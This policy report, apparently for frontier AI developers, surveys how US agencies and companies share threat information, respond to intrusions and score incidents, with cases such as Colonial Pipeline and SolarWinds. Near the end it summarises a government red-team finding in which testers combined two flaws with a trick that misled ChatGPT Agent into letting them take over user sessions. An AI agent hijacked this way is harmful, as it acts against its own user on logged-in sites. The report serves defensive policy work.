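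The administration has also disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint unit of the Justice and Commerce Departments that had brought 25 criminal cases over technology theft by the end of 2024. A White House official told The New York Times that the administration had taken other counterintelligence and enforcement measures.

### Hersman's proposal for an AI threat fusion center

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a permanent centre where intelligence agencies and frontier AI developers would share classified and company information. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at GovAI, used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction. She wrote the paper in July, a month after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models over their hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed the decision and restored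 access on June 30, after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman thinks the two sides had to make up the rules as they went along because they had no shared set of facts.

The centre would let AI developers and intelligence agencies share information that the other side lacks. For example, a developer may notice a customer persistently asking a model about growing a dangerous virus, but the customer could be a student or a weapons scientist. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign weapons programme is stuck on exactly that step, but it can't see the customer's questions. The two currently have no routine, classified way to share what they know.

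Under Hersman's plan, the centre's staff would do this every day. They would also run classified tests of new models, assess the risk of publishing sensitive scientific data and pass on warnings in a crisis. She would start with biological threats, because companies and agencies already have some ways to share information about hacking.

Most of a developer's employees could not get clearances, so Hersman suggests a small core of cleared experts, one-time access for others and declassified extracts for wider use. Companies would lend staff to the proposed centre and help cover its costs. They would also share suspicious patterns and high-risk prompts with it, but no identifiable user logs. The government could not use this information to punish the companies, and the centre would stay separate from law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection.

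The plan depends on legal protections that may take a long time to arrange. Hersman says that a company could break export control law by sharing a finding about weapons, and that competitors who share information with each other may face antitrust complaints. She thinks the export control problem may require a change in the law, but she also wants the government to act within 120 days and accept imperfect solutions. Without these protections, company lawyers will probably advise sharing very little.

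The separation from law enforcement also needs more work. If a developer reports a customer who seems to be making a biological weapon, the FBI must be able to investigate. A better rule would protect the reporting developer but not the customer.

Companies might also withhold embarrassing information. The think tank CNAS (2025) expects voluntary sharing between AI companies and the government to be insufficient as companies come to have more to lose from openness. Hersman proposes attracting companies with useful intelligence, protection from liability and a share in running the centre, but that share would also give them influence over a body that tests their models.

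A more basic limitation for a developer worried about losing its weights is that the proposed centre would focus first on people who misuse models rather than people who steal them, though it would accept evidence of foreign targeting. Developers could get better warnings about theft sooner if the FBI had more counterintelligence agents who understand AI companies.

The 120-day deadline in NSPM-11 for building partnerships with AI companies, which Hersman hoped to use, passed in early October 2026. The government does not appear to have created the centre. In November, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to guard against the misuse of advanced AI by foreign states and criminals. The task force may cover some of the same threats, but companies that report problems to it will be reporting them to prosecutors.

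## Which councils and legal protections let companies and agencies share threat information?

Any company may tell a federal agency about a threat to its computers, but many hesitate because the report could end up in a newspaper, a lawsuit or a regulator's file. Two laws reduce these risks. Neither requires a company to belong to a listed sector, although one covers only information about critical infrastructure. The other, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it.

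Companies and agencies can also talk in closed advisory councils. DHS abolished the legal framework for these councils in March 2025 and announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. The new councils did not seem to be fully working by early November.

### Why the councils meet in private

Under the old system, each sector had two councils. Companies and trade associations formed the sector coordinating council and set its rules. The government coordinating council brought together the sector risk management agency, other federal agencies, and often state and local officials. The two councils met together to discuss threats, plan exercises and agree on priorities. Companies could also jointly tell officials that a planned programme would not work.

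Group advice of this kind normally falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. An agency that sets up a committee of outsiders to advise it must announce the meetings, let the public attend, balance the membership and keep public records. Congress had a sensible aim, to stop industries from influencing officials in secret, but the rules suit security discussions badly. If electricity companies said in an open meeting which substations had no spare transformers, a saboteur could use the information. An agency can close a meeting to the public, but it must still usually give 15 days' notice, which is too slow during an attack.

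Congress therefore let DHS exempt advisory committees from the 1972 act, and in 2006 DHS used that power to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). A former CISA official explains in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that the exemption let the councils meet quickly and choose members for their expertise. The exemption did not shield their records from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request government documents, so a company that shared a sensitive document in a closed meeting still needed separate legal protection for it.

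The exemption matters only for collective advice. Without it, an AI developer can still talk to CISA or the FBI individually, and an agency can still brief a group of companies as long as it does not ask them for a joint recommendation.

### The gap after March 2025

In March 2025, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) along with other DHS advisory bodies. This left the sector coordinating councils without a legal way to give agencies joint advice in private. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, infrastructure owners felt blindsided, and many lost access to threat intelligence and support they had relied on.

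Some channels stayed open, including the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA works with companies on current threats. CISA (2025) had published a playbook for the collaborative that January on how companies can voluntarily share AI security information. The former CISA official argues that none of these channels replaced a steady forum where a whole sector could work out its needs with the government.

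The gap lasted about 16 months. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) points out that Chinese hackers were seeking lasting access to American infrastructure at the time, partly so that they could disrupt services in a crisis. It is unclear how much useful information went unshared, because the evidence is mostly complaints from companies and former officials, who had reason to prefer the old arrangement.

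### How ANCHOR-CI works

DHS established ANCHOR-CI (Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure) on July 1, 2026, through a Federal Register notice. Its four types of councils advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director.

| Type of council | Purpose | Possible use for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Continues the work of the old sector coordinating councils | A seat on the information technology council |
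| Cross-sector | Deals with threats that affect several sectors | A council on AI threats, which the former CISA official gives as an example |
| Industry | Deals with problems that do not fit neatly into one sector | A council of AI developers and cloud companies |
| Regional | Helps state and local governments with risks in their area | Planning for the power and water that a data centre needs |

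CISA appoints the members from companies, trade associations, state and local governments and other sources. Members can include infrastructure operators and organisations with "direct responsibility for cybersecurity", according to the DHS filing quoted by Smart Cities Dive. An AI developer might therefore qualify even if it rents all its data centres.

CISA's director can approve or remove any member of a sector council, but published accounts of the notice mention no power to add companies to the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. A seat on the information technology council would let OpenAI attend the council's closed meetings, but it would not make OpenAI's systems critical infrastructure or entitle the company to other services.

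The director's control could help AI developers, because the old councils' own rules sometimes kept new members out. It could also make members less frank, because a company may hesitate to criticise CISA's warnings if the director can remove it from the council.

ANCHOR-CI is exempt from the 1972 act, as CIPAC was, although CyberScoop presented the exemption as a key difference between the two. ANCHOR-CI will run for two years, until mid-2028, unless the Secretary extends it, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*.

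The councils may take some time to become useful. In early November, Representative Bennie Thompson, the Democrat likely to lead the House Homeland Security Committee from January, said he would make sure that ANCHOR-CI was "eventually up and running" (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). A developer that wants a seat should ask CISA now, while it is still forming the councils.

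### ISACs and the missing AI centre

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a body, usually a non-profit, through which organisations in one sector warn each other about threats. For example, a bank that finds a new kind of malicious email can send the details to its ISAC. Analysts there can remove the bank's name, compare the email with other reports and alert the other members. ISACs do not need ANCHOR-CI for this, because their members exchange warnings rather than advise the government.

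Most ISACs label their alerts to show how widely recipients may share them. In the usual scheme, the Traffic Light Protocol, "red" means only the named recipients may see an alert, and "clear" means anyone may. WaterISAC, the water sector's centre, marked its notice about ANCHOR-CI as clear.

Members pay for most ISACs through annual fees. The federal government has also supported some of them, but CISA ended its agreement to support the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, on September 30, 2025 (Wood, 2025, *CISA confirms its ending MS-ISAC support*). Losing federal support would matter little to a frontier AI developer, which can afford the fees. The obvious ISAC for it to join is the information technology sector's.

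AI developers may still want a centre of their own, because a general technology ISAC may know little about protecting model weights. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told DHS to set up an AI-ISAC with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, then a senior CISA official and later the agency's acting director, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There is no sign that the centre had opened by early December 2026.

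The AI-ISAC may not focus on developers even if it opens. The plan describes its purpose as sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors, so it could mainly serve organisations that use AI, such as hospitals and power companies. Those organisations need to know how attackers trick a chatbot. Developers need different information, including who is trying to steal their model weights.

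In August 2026, an industry group linked to Nvidia announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). A month earlier, the White House had announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about software flaws.

### What the 2015 law protects

AI developers sometimes see attacks before the government does. In one case described by CNAS (2026), Anthropic's own monitoring detected an attack that humans only supervised. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share this kind of information.

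It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as an intruder's internet address, a malicious file or an unfixed software flaw, and also "defensive measures", such as a rule for blocking the intruder. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists the main protections:

- People cannot successfully sue a company for sharing information in the way the law allows.
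- Competitors can exchange threat information without breaking antitrust law.
- Federal and state agencies do not have to release the information under disclosure laws.

Agencies may not use an indicator that a company shares to take enforcement action against that company for its lawful activities. Sharing an indicator also does not waive legal privilege, which keeps a company's communications with its lawyers confidential.

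A company that shares threat information must do so for a cybersecurity purpose, and must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. To be protected from lawsuits when it shares with the government, it generally has to use the channels that DHS set up for this purpose. A security chief who only phones an FBI agent may not have that protection, so she should also send the same indicators to CISA.

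One of these channels is Automated Indicator Sharing. A company signs an agreement and sets up a computer that exchanges indicators with a government server, so that its security software can use new ones immediately. Most of the indicators in the system come from government agencies. Companies can also send reports through other routes, such as an ISAC.

The law applies to private entities in general, so a frontier AI developer can use it whether or not it owns critical infrastructure. The law clearly covers a hacker who breaks in to copy model weights. Its coverage of distillation is less certain, because a rival may collect a model's answers through ordinary customer accounts, and the law excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service. If the rival used stolen passwords or fake identities, a developer could point to them as signs of a more serious attack.

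Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need. He would still like Congress to add distillation attacks explicitly, which would save developers from relying on a lawyer's interpretation.

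### Whether Congress will renew it

Congress originally set the law to expire after ten years. Its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress has passed three short extensions, the latest in a stopgap funding bill that moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026. As of December 5, Congress has shown no sign of renewing it again.

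The law has broad support. The Trump administration wants a straightforward extension, and 35 business groups asked Congress on November 1 for another ten years. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House included the ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee. He will not support a long renewal without a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

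Paul will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who is in line to replace him, has co-sponsored a ten-year extension. Congress will probably pass another short extension before then, since it has already passed three, but it has also let the law lapse twice.

If the law lapsed, sharing would not become illegal, and information already shared under it would keep its protection. A developer should decide in advance what it would still share after a lapse, so that its engineers do not have to wait for a lawyer during an attack.

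### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

Congress created a separate protection in the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which has no expiry date. This protection suits sensitive details about a site's weaknesses, such as the results of a protective security advisor's survey. DHS calls qualifying information "Protected Critical Infrastructure Information."

Information qualifies for protection only if the company gives it to DHS voluntarily, with a written request for protection. The information must also concern the security of critical infrastructure, or of a system that critical infrastructure depends on, and must not normally be public. DHS treats the submission as protected while it checks whether it qualifies.

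Once information has this status, agencies cannot release it under the Freedom of Information Act or state disclosure laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use the government's copy directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year. Officials can still use it to investigate crimes or give it to Congress.

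A company cannot use the 2002 act to hide an embarrassing document. Even after the company gives DHS a copy, a regulator that already has the power to demand the document can still do so, and a court can still order the company to hand over its own copy.

The 2002 act relies on the general definition of critical infrastructure, so a developer outside the listed sectors can qualify, but it has to explain why its systems matter. That should be easy for a data centre that hospitals or banks depend on, but harder for unreleased model weights, because nobody depends on them yet. For the weights, the developer would have to argue that theft could seriously damage national security.

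The table applies both laws to information that an AI developer might want to share.

| Information | 2015 law | 2002 law |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses used by someone trying to copy model weights | Covered | Covered if the weights or the systems holding them count as critical infrastructure |
| Weak points in a data centre's fence and backup power | Probably not covered | Covered if the data centre counts as critical infrastructure |
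| Customer accounts that a rival uses for distillation | Uncertain | Probably not covered |
| A foreign agent's approach to an engineer at a conference | Probably not covered | Possibly covered, if it is part of a threat to critical infrastructure |

The last row shows a serious gap for frontier AI developers, since recruiting an employee is one of the more likely ways for a foreign government to get a model's weights. The developer can still report a recruitment attempt to the FBI, but it should first ask how the FBI will protect the report.

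### Why companies still withhold information

The two lapses in the 2015 law were a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, although the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. The lapses were short, and companies that already exchanged information could rely on their existing contracts and habits. Frontier AI developers are relatively new to sharing threat information, so uncertainty may affect them more than it affects banks or security firms.

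Fear of lawsuits is still a common reason not to share threat information. Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office named uncertainty about liability as a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times. The 2015 law protects a company from being sued for sharing a warning, but a customer whose data leaked can still sue over the poor security that allowed the leak.

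The antitrust protection is also narrow. Two developers can warn each other about a hacker, but the law does not let them agree on prices, and it would not clearly cover an agreement to delay a new model. Close competitors will probably want a lawyer to review any exchange that goes beyond technical details.

Some companies worry that a voluntary report will lead to regulation. Agencies can't use a threat indicator to punish the company that shared it, but they can draw on it when they write new cybersecurity rules. A developer that opposes such rules may prefer to share little, and a promise of confidentiality probably won't change its mind.

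Other companies fear a leak. Secrets can get out through disclosure laws, but hackers can also break into the government's own sharing systems, as the InfraGard breach showed. A developer can limit the damage by sharing only what others need to defend themselves. For example, it can share the address an attacker used, which helps everyone, and withhold a diagram of where it keeps its weights, which would mainly help a thief.

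Companies also share less when they get little back. Daniel said CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts in funding and staff. A developer that reports an attack and hears nothing may not report the next one, however well the law protects it. CISA could reduce this problem without waiting for Congress by telling each company what it did with the report and whether anyone else had seen the same attacker.

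## Who helps after an intrusion, and who gets help first?

A company that finds an intruder in its network can get free help from two federal agencies. The FBI investigates the attacker, which officials call threat response. CISA helps the company remove the attacker and recover, which officials call asset response. Most large companies also hire a commercial response firm to do the bulk of the repair work.

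No law or published plan guarantees that owners of critical infrastructure will get help first. Officials are supposed to prioritize the most harmful incidents, and they judge harm partly by how many people depend on the victim's services. The theft of a model could therefore rank below a pipeline outage, because the developer's services would keep running.

### The division of work under PPD-41

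Barack Obama's July 2016 directive *United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, better known as Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), assigns federal agencies their roles after a cyber incident. The Justice Department leads threat response through the FBI, whose agents collect evidence at the victim's site, try to identify the attacker and look for ways to disrupt the attack. DHS leads asset response through CISA, which gives the victim technical help and looks for other organisations with the same weakness. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which a company will rarely see directly.

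A company needs to call only one agency, because the first agency to learn of an incident must quickly tell the others. The company still deals with its own customers, lawyers and reporters. Federal responders generally let the victim decide whom to notify, and they try to agree on an approach with the victim before making any public statement. This should reassure a developer worried about publicity, though it does not guarantee secrecy.

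PPD-41 also covers "significant" incidents, which are likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public safety or certain other national interests. For these, the agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary team of senior officials who agree on priorities and assign staff.

PPD-41 is probably still in force in late 2026, as there is no sign of a published order amending or replacing it. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft released for comment that December, kept the same division of work. CISA does not appear to have issued a final version. The intelligence part is less settled, because in August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to fold the centre that PPD-41 put in charge of that work into other parts of her office.

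CISA's role is more secure because section 659 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code requires its response teams, so a President could not abolish them just by replacing the directive.

### What a CISA response team does

CISA acts at the company's request. It normally asks the company to sign a request for technical assistance, which gives CISA permission to examine its systems and data. A developer's lawyers should check which systems the request covers, what CISA may copy and whether it may pass the material to the FBI. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company will probably have to consent too. CISA can add specialists from private companies to its team, but section 659 requires the victim's approval, so a developer can keep a competitor's engineers away from its weights.

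CISA's *Cyber Incident Response* lists four kinds of engagement: remote assistance, an advisory deployment, a remote deployment and an on-site deployment. In each, the team tries to find the root cause by looking for the attacker's techniques and the traces they leave, such as a new administrator account or a login at an odd hour. At an AI developer, the team could sensibly start with records of who opened the weight files and where large amounts of data went.

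The team then helps the company plan how to shut the intruder out. Responders often watch the intruder first, because someone who loses one way in may return through another. Waiting is risky when the intruder can reach model weights, since copying them may take only hours. The developer should disconnect the machines that hold the weights immediately, even if that alerts the intruder.

CISA also analyses malicious software that victims submit. According to CISA's *Detection and Prevention*, a page archived in January 2021, its laboratory has a secure facility where analysts can work with intelligence agencies. The response team delivered a written report 30 to 60 days after finishing its work. That is too late to help contain the intrusion, though the report can help a company prevent another.

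CISA is more selective when a company only suspects an intruder. According to CISA's *Cyber Threat Hunting*, the agency offers its hunting service only for assets that relate to national critical functions and fit government priorities.

### CISA compared with a commercial response firm

| | CISA | Commercial response firm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Free | Often high; many companies pay an annual retainer |
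| Speed | No guaranteed start | Often guaranteed under a retainer |
| Work | Finds the cause and advises on removal and recovery | Can also rebuild systems and stay for months |
| Special knowledge | Classified intelligence and reports from other victims | What the firm has seen at its own clients |
| Whom it serves | The victim and the country | The victim, often under the direction of its lawyers |

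A frontier AI developer should hire a commercial incident response firm in advance and treat CISA's help as a supplement. CISA seems to see its role in much the same way. In the part of its services catalogue for federal agencies, CISA (2022) described its incident response as "augmentation" and offered it for incidents of national security interest.

CISA's expertise is most valuable when the agency recognises an attacker from another victim's network. If CISA can declassify what it knows, it could tell a commercial firm in an hour what the firm might take a week to work out.

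The agency also has few specialists. In 2024, CISA officials told GAO that four employees and five contractors handled threat hunting and incident response for operational technology, such as the control systems in pipelines, and that this was too few to respond to significant attacks in several places at once. CISA has since cut staff. It plans to hire a contractor to support its response and hunting work, but Washington Technology's *CISA sketches out timeline for incident response, threat hunting contract* (2026) reports that the agency does not expect to award the contract until the third quarter of 2027.

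### The six severity levels

Federal agencies rate cyber incidents on a scale from 0 to 5. According to the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, the scale helps them agree on how urgent an incident is, how senior the officials in charge should be and how much to invest in the response.

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency | An imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives |
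| 4 | Severe | Likely to cause significant harm to public safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| 3 | High | Likely to cause demonstrable harm to one of these or to public confidence |
| 2 | Medium | May cause such harm |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to cause such harm |
| 0 | Baseline | Unconfirmed or trivial |

In CISA's 2024 draft plan, incidents at level 3 and above count as significant. Agencies in the Cyber Response Group, a White House body, decide the level by consensus, and the National Security Council settles disagreements.

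Only level 5 mentions critical infrastructure, and it refers to a threat to services, not to the victim's status. A power company's loss of a customer list could be rated level 1, while a back door into federal agencies through a software company's product could be rated level 4. The scale's chart of attackers' aims ranks stealing information below causing physical damage or shutting down a key service, but officials must also consider the incident's scope, so they could still rate a theft at level 3 or 4.

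### How CISA scores an incident

CISA also has a more detailed method, the National Cyber Incident Scoring System. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) lists its eight factors:

- Functional impact is the effect on the victim's services.
- Observed activity is how far the attacker has got, from preparation to causing damage.
- Location is the part of the network where the activity took place.
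- Actor characterization is what analysts know about the attacker.
- Information impact is what data the attacker stole or destroyed.
- Recoverability is how hard it is to undo the damage.
- Cross-sector dependency is how much other sectors rely on the victim.
- Potential impact is how badly the country would suffer if the victim's services failed completely.

As *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains, the score is a weighted average from 0 to 100:

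score = (weight 1 × factor score 1) + … + (weight 8 × factor score 8)

Here the eight weights add up to 1. CISA does not publish the weights it uses. It offers a demonstration tool, but US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* warns that the tool's settings are notional and differ from the agency's own.

The score determines an incident's priority level. According to a copy of CISA's description on GitHub, that level determines how urgently the agency acts and which kinds of help it has approved in advance. A few points could therefore make a big difference to the help a victim gets.

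Membership in a listed sector is not one of the eight factors. The closest are cross-sector dependency and potential impact, which usually favour infrastructure companies because so many people rely on them. An AI developer could score well on both if hospitals and banks could not work without its models, even if the government had not listed AI as a sector.

### Whether infrastructure owners have a place in the queue

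The law does not guarantee infrastructure owners priority. As of September 2026, CISA's director could still refuse any request for help, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*.

PPD-41 comes closest to guaranteeing help. It requires the government to form a coordination group when a significant incident affects a company on the section 9 list, the confidential list of owners whose failure could be catastrophic. Such a company can count on senior officials' attention, but the directive does not guarantee a response team or set a deadline. A company not on the list can also get a coordination group if the White House orders it or if two agencies request it.

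Whether a developer counts as critical infrastructure may still matter when CISA staff first read its request for help. CISA says its response service covers incidents in the critical infrastructure sectors and at government bodies, although the law lets it help anyone. A developer should say in its first message that it belongs to the information technology sector, and name any vital services that depend on it.

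### The Cyber Response and Recovery Fund

In November 2021, Congress created a fund for incidents too large for agencies' normal budgets. The Secretary of Homeland Security can open the fund by declaring a significant incident after consulting the National Cyber Director. Under section 677b of the U.S. Code, the incident must have happened or be about to happen, and other resources must be likely to fall short. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

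Private companies can benefit even if they do not own critical infrastructure. CISA can use the fund to pay for technical help, with or without asking for repayment. It can also give companies grants to replace damaged equipment or hire technical staff. The Secretary must publish a declaration within 72 hours, without naming the companies affected.

The government appears never to have used the fund to respond to an incident. There is no sign of a published declaration, and OpenOMB, a website that publishes the White House budget office's spending approvals, shows no spending from the first year's money. OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund* (2025) estimates that the whole $19.95 million would carry over into fiscal year 2026. Congress provided $20 million a year for five years, less a small transfer to the inspector general, and the money is available until September 2028.

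Officials may have held back partly because the fund's conditions are strict. They were also slow to prepare. In November 2022, a year after Congress created the fund, the budget office was still withholding the second year's money until DHS explained how it would run the fund, according to an earlier OpenOMB record.

The fund would probably not help a single frontier AI developer. The theft of its weights might well count as significant, but a rich company with a response firm on retainer could hardly show that other resources were insufficient. The fund is better suited to an attack on hundreds of small utilities or hospitals, though even then each victim would get little. If all five years' money is intact, it comes to about $100 million, or $100,000 each for a thousand victims.

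### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. On May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of its computers. The attackers, a criminal group called DarkSide, had locked files on the office network. Colonial did not know whether they could also reach the pipeline's controls, so it shut down the whole pipeline within about an hour.

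Colonial hired the response firm Mandiant and contacted the FBI that day. Four days later, CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told a Senate committee that Colonial had not contacted CISA directly. The FBI had brought CISA in, and CISA was still waiting for technical details it could use to warn others. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million on May 8 and began restarting the pipeline on May 12.

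The government did little of the repair work on Colonial's network. It helped more with the fuel shortage, by letting tanker drivers work longer hours and relaxing fuel rules. CISA and the FBI published advice on DarkSide on May 11, which helped other companies more than Colonial. In June, the Justice Department recovered 63.7 bitcoins, then worth about $2.3 million, of the roughly 75 that Colonial had paid.

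Colonial clearly owned critical infrastructure, and the White House was closely involved, but the case offers little evidence of how CISA decides whom to help first, because officials said on May 10 that Colonial had not asked for federal cyber help. The company was using a commercial firm and mainly needed the government for things no firm could do, such as changing the rules for fuel deliveries and seizing the attackers' money.

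### SolarWinds and OpenAI

In 2020, Russian intelligence hid a back door in updates to network management software from the Texas company SolarWinds. The security firm FireEye had already called in the FBI about a theft from its own network when its investigation uncovered the back door that December. On December 13, the day the news became public, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the software. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a coordination group within days.

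The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the hackers had gone on to exploit. The hackers stole information and did not shut down any major service, so an intrusion can get the highest level of attention without causing an outage. However, much of the urgency was because federal agencies were among the victims. For most of the companies, the visible federal help was published guidance and a free tool for finding traces of the hackers in Microsoft's cloud services.

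The most relevant case for AI developers involved no federal response. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board, but not the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not see the breach as a threat to national security.

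They may have been right, but a company is badly placed to judge that alone. The FBI could have compared the intrusion with others and checked whether the hacker had worked for a foreign state before.

Small organisations, such as the utility in Littleton, may benefit most from on-site federal responders because they lack Colonial's money or OpenAI's engineers.

### Stolen weights compared with a pipeline outage

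Suppose an intruder uses an employee's stolen password to copy a frontier model's weights, and every service keeps running. On the same day, a criminal group locks the office computers of a fuel pipeline company, which shuts its pipeline for several days. The table shows how both incidents score on CISA's eight factors.

All the points, on a scale from 0 to 100, are assumptions because CISA's own settings are secret. The last column lists what the example assumes beyond the two scenario descriptions.

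| Factor | Stolen weights | Pipeline outage | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | 0: no service fails | 100: fuel stops flowing | None |
| Observed activity | 75: the intruder got in and copied files | 100: the attack stopped operations | None |
| Location | 75: machines that hold the weights | 25: office network | None |
| Actor characterization | 100: foreign intelligence service | 50: criminal group | The thief works for a foreign state |
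| Information impact | 100: a complete copy of the weights | 50: business files | The criminals also stole files |
| Recoverability | 100: nobody can recall the copy | 50: several days' work | None |
| Cross-sector dependency | 25: a few vital services rely on the developer | 100: airports, lorries and emergency services need the fuel | How much other sectors rely on each company |
| Potential impact | 50: a total failure would disrupt many businesses | 100: a total failure would cause a regional fuel crisis | How bad a total failure would be |
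| **Average with equal weights** | **66** | **72** | Equal weights |

With equal weights, the pipeline scores slightly higher than the theft. If CISA doubles the weight of the three factors about services (functional impact, cross-sector dependency and potential impact), the pipeline leads by 80 to 55. If it instead doubles the weight of information impact and recoverability, the theft leads by 73 to 68. So an outsider cannot tell which victim CISA would put first.

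The score also depends on who the attacker is. On the first day, the developer may know only that someone used a stolen password. If analysts give an unknown attacker 25 points instead of 100, the equal-weight score for the theft falls from 66 to 56. The developer can raise the score by quickly sharing evidence of the thief's identity, such as the internet addresses the thief used.

On the 0 to 5 scale, the pipeline outage would probably be level 3 or 4. The theft would be level 3 if officials thought it likely to harm national security, and level 2 if they thought it only might. To judge this, they would need to know what the model can do, so the developer should tell them straight away if the model is unusually good at hacking or helping with weapons research.

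CISA's method measures potential impact by what would happen if the victim's services failed. It therefore misses the harm from a stolen model, which occurs elsewhere while the developer's services run normally. CISA could fix this by adding a factor for the harm a thief could do with what was stolen.

A high score from CISA would also be less useful to the developer than to the pipeline company. CISA's team could help find the intruder and make sure the copying had stopped, but it could not get the weights back. The FBI has a small chance of recovering them if it acts quickly. Thieves often move large files through rented servers, and if one is in the United States or a friendly country, agents may be able to have it seized before the thief moves the files on. The developer should call its FBI field office as soon as it suspects a theft, without waiting for its commercial firm to confirm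 it.

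## What do frontier AI developers already receive without designation?

The largest AI developers do not belong to a designated AI sector, but they already have closer contact with the federal government than most infrastructure owners do. Government specialists test their models, and the NSA talks to them privately about discoveries that could threaten national security.

Most of this contact concerns how people could misuse a model. Very little seems to help developers prevent theft of their model weights. Developers mostly pay for that protection themselves, and several have hired former intelligence officers. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on a widely used scale. That is too low to keep out a capable foreign government.

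### The known contacts

The evidence for these contacts is uneven. In the table, "documented" means an agency or company has described the contact publicly, "reported" means a named news outlet has, and "unknown" means there is no reliable public account. The middle columns separate the help developers get from the help they give.

| Contact | What developers get | What the government gets | Evidence |
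|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Reports of flaws in their products | Early access to new models | Documented for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Anthropic's work with nuclear weapons experts | Help in spotting dangerous questions | A model that is harder to misuse | Documented |
| NSA model testing | Possibly test results | Access to models | Programme documented; participants unknown |
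| NSA talks about encryption | A look at proposed rules | News of discoveries, and a pause in the research | Reported; the companies have confirmed the discoveries |
| White House talks on safety measures, August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Reported |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse, July 2026 | Information about software flaws | The flaws that developers find | Documented; results unknown |
| CISA and NSA guidance on test environments, October 2026 | Free advice | Nothing directly | Documented |
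| Defence contracts | Payment and a route to clearances and NSA services | Models and engineers | Some documented; no full list of classified contracts |
| Classified briefings on who is trying to steal weights | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Developers can also use the channels open to any company, such as CISA's scans and the FBI's field offices. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether it uses them, or how many of its staff hold security clearances. Companies have good reason not to disclose this, because spies would also want the information.

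### Testing by the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for dangerous abilities and security flaws. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release. In return, it planned to suggest safety improvements.

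In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two security flaws it hadn't known about in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a trick that misled the AI, the testers could take over the agent's session and act as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

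CAISI gave OpenAI help that a company would otherwise have to buy from penetration testers. That help protected ChatGPT's customers, but not the model's weights. Someone who wanted the weights would attack OpenAI's internal systems, which CAISI does not appear to test.

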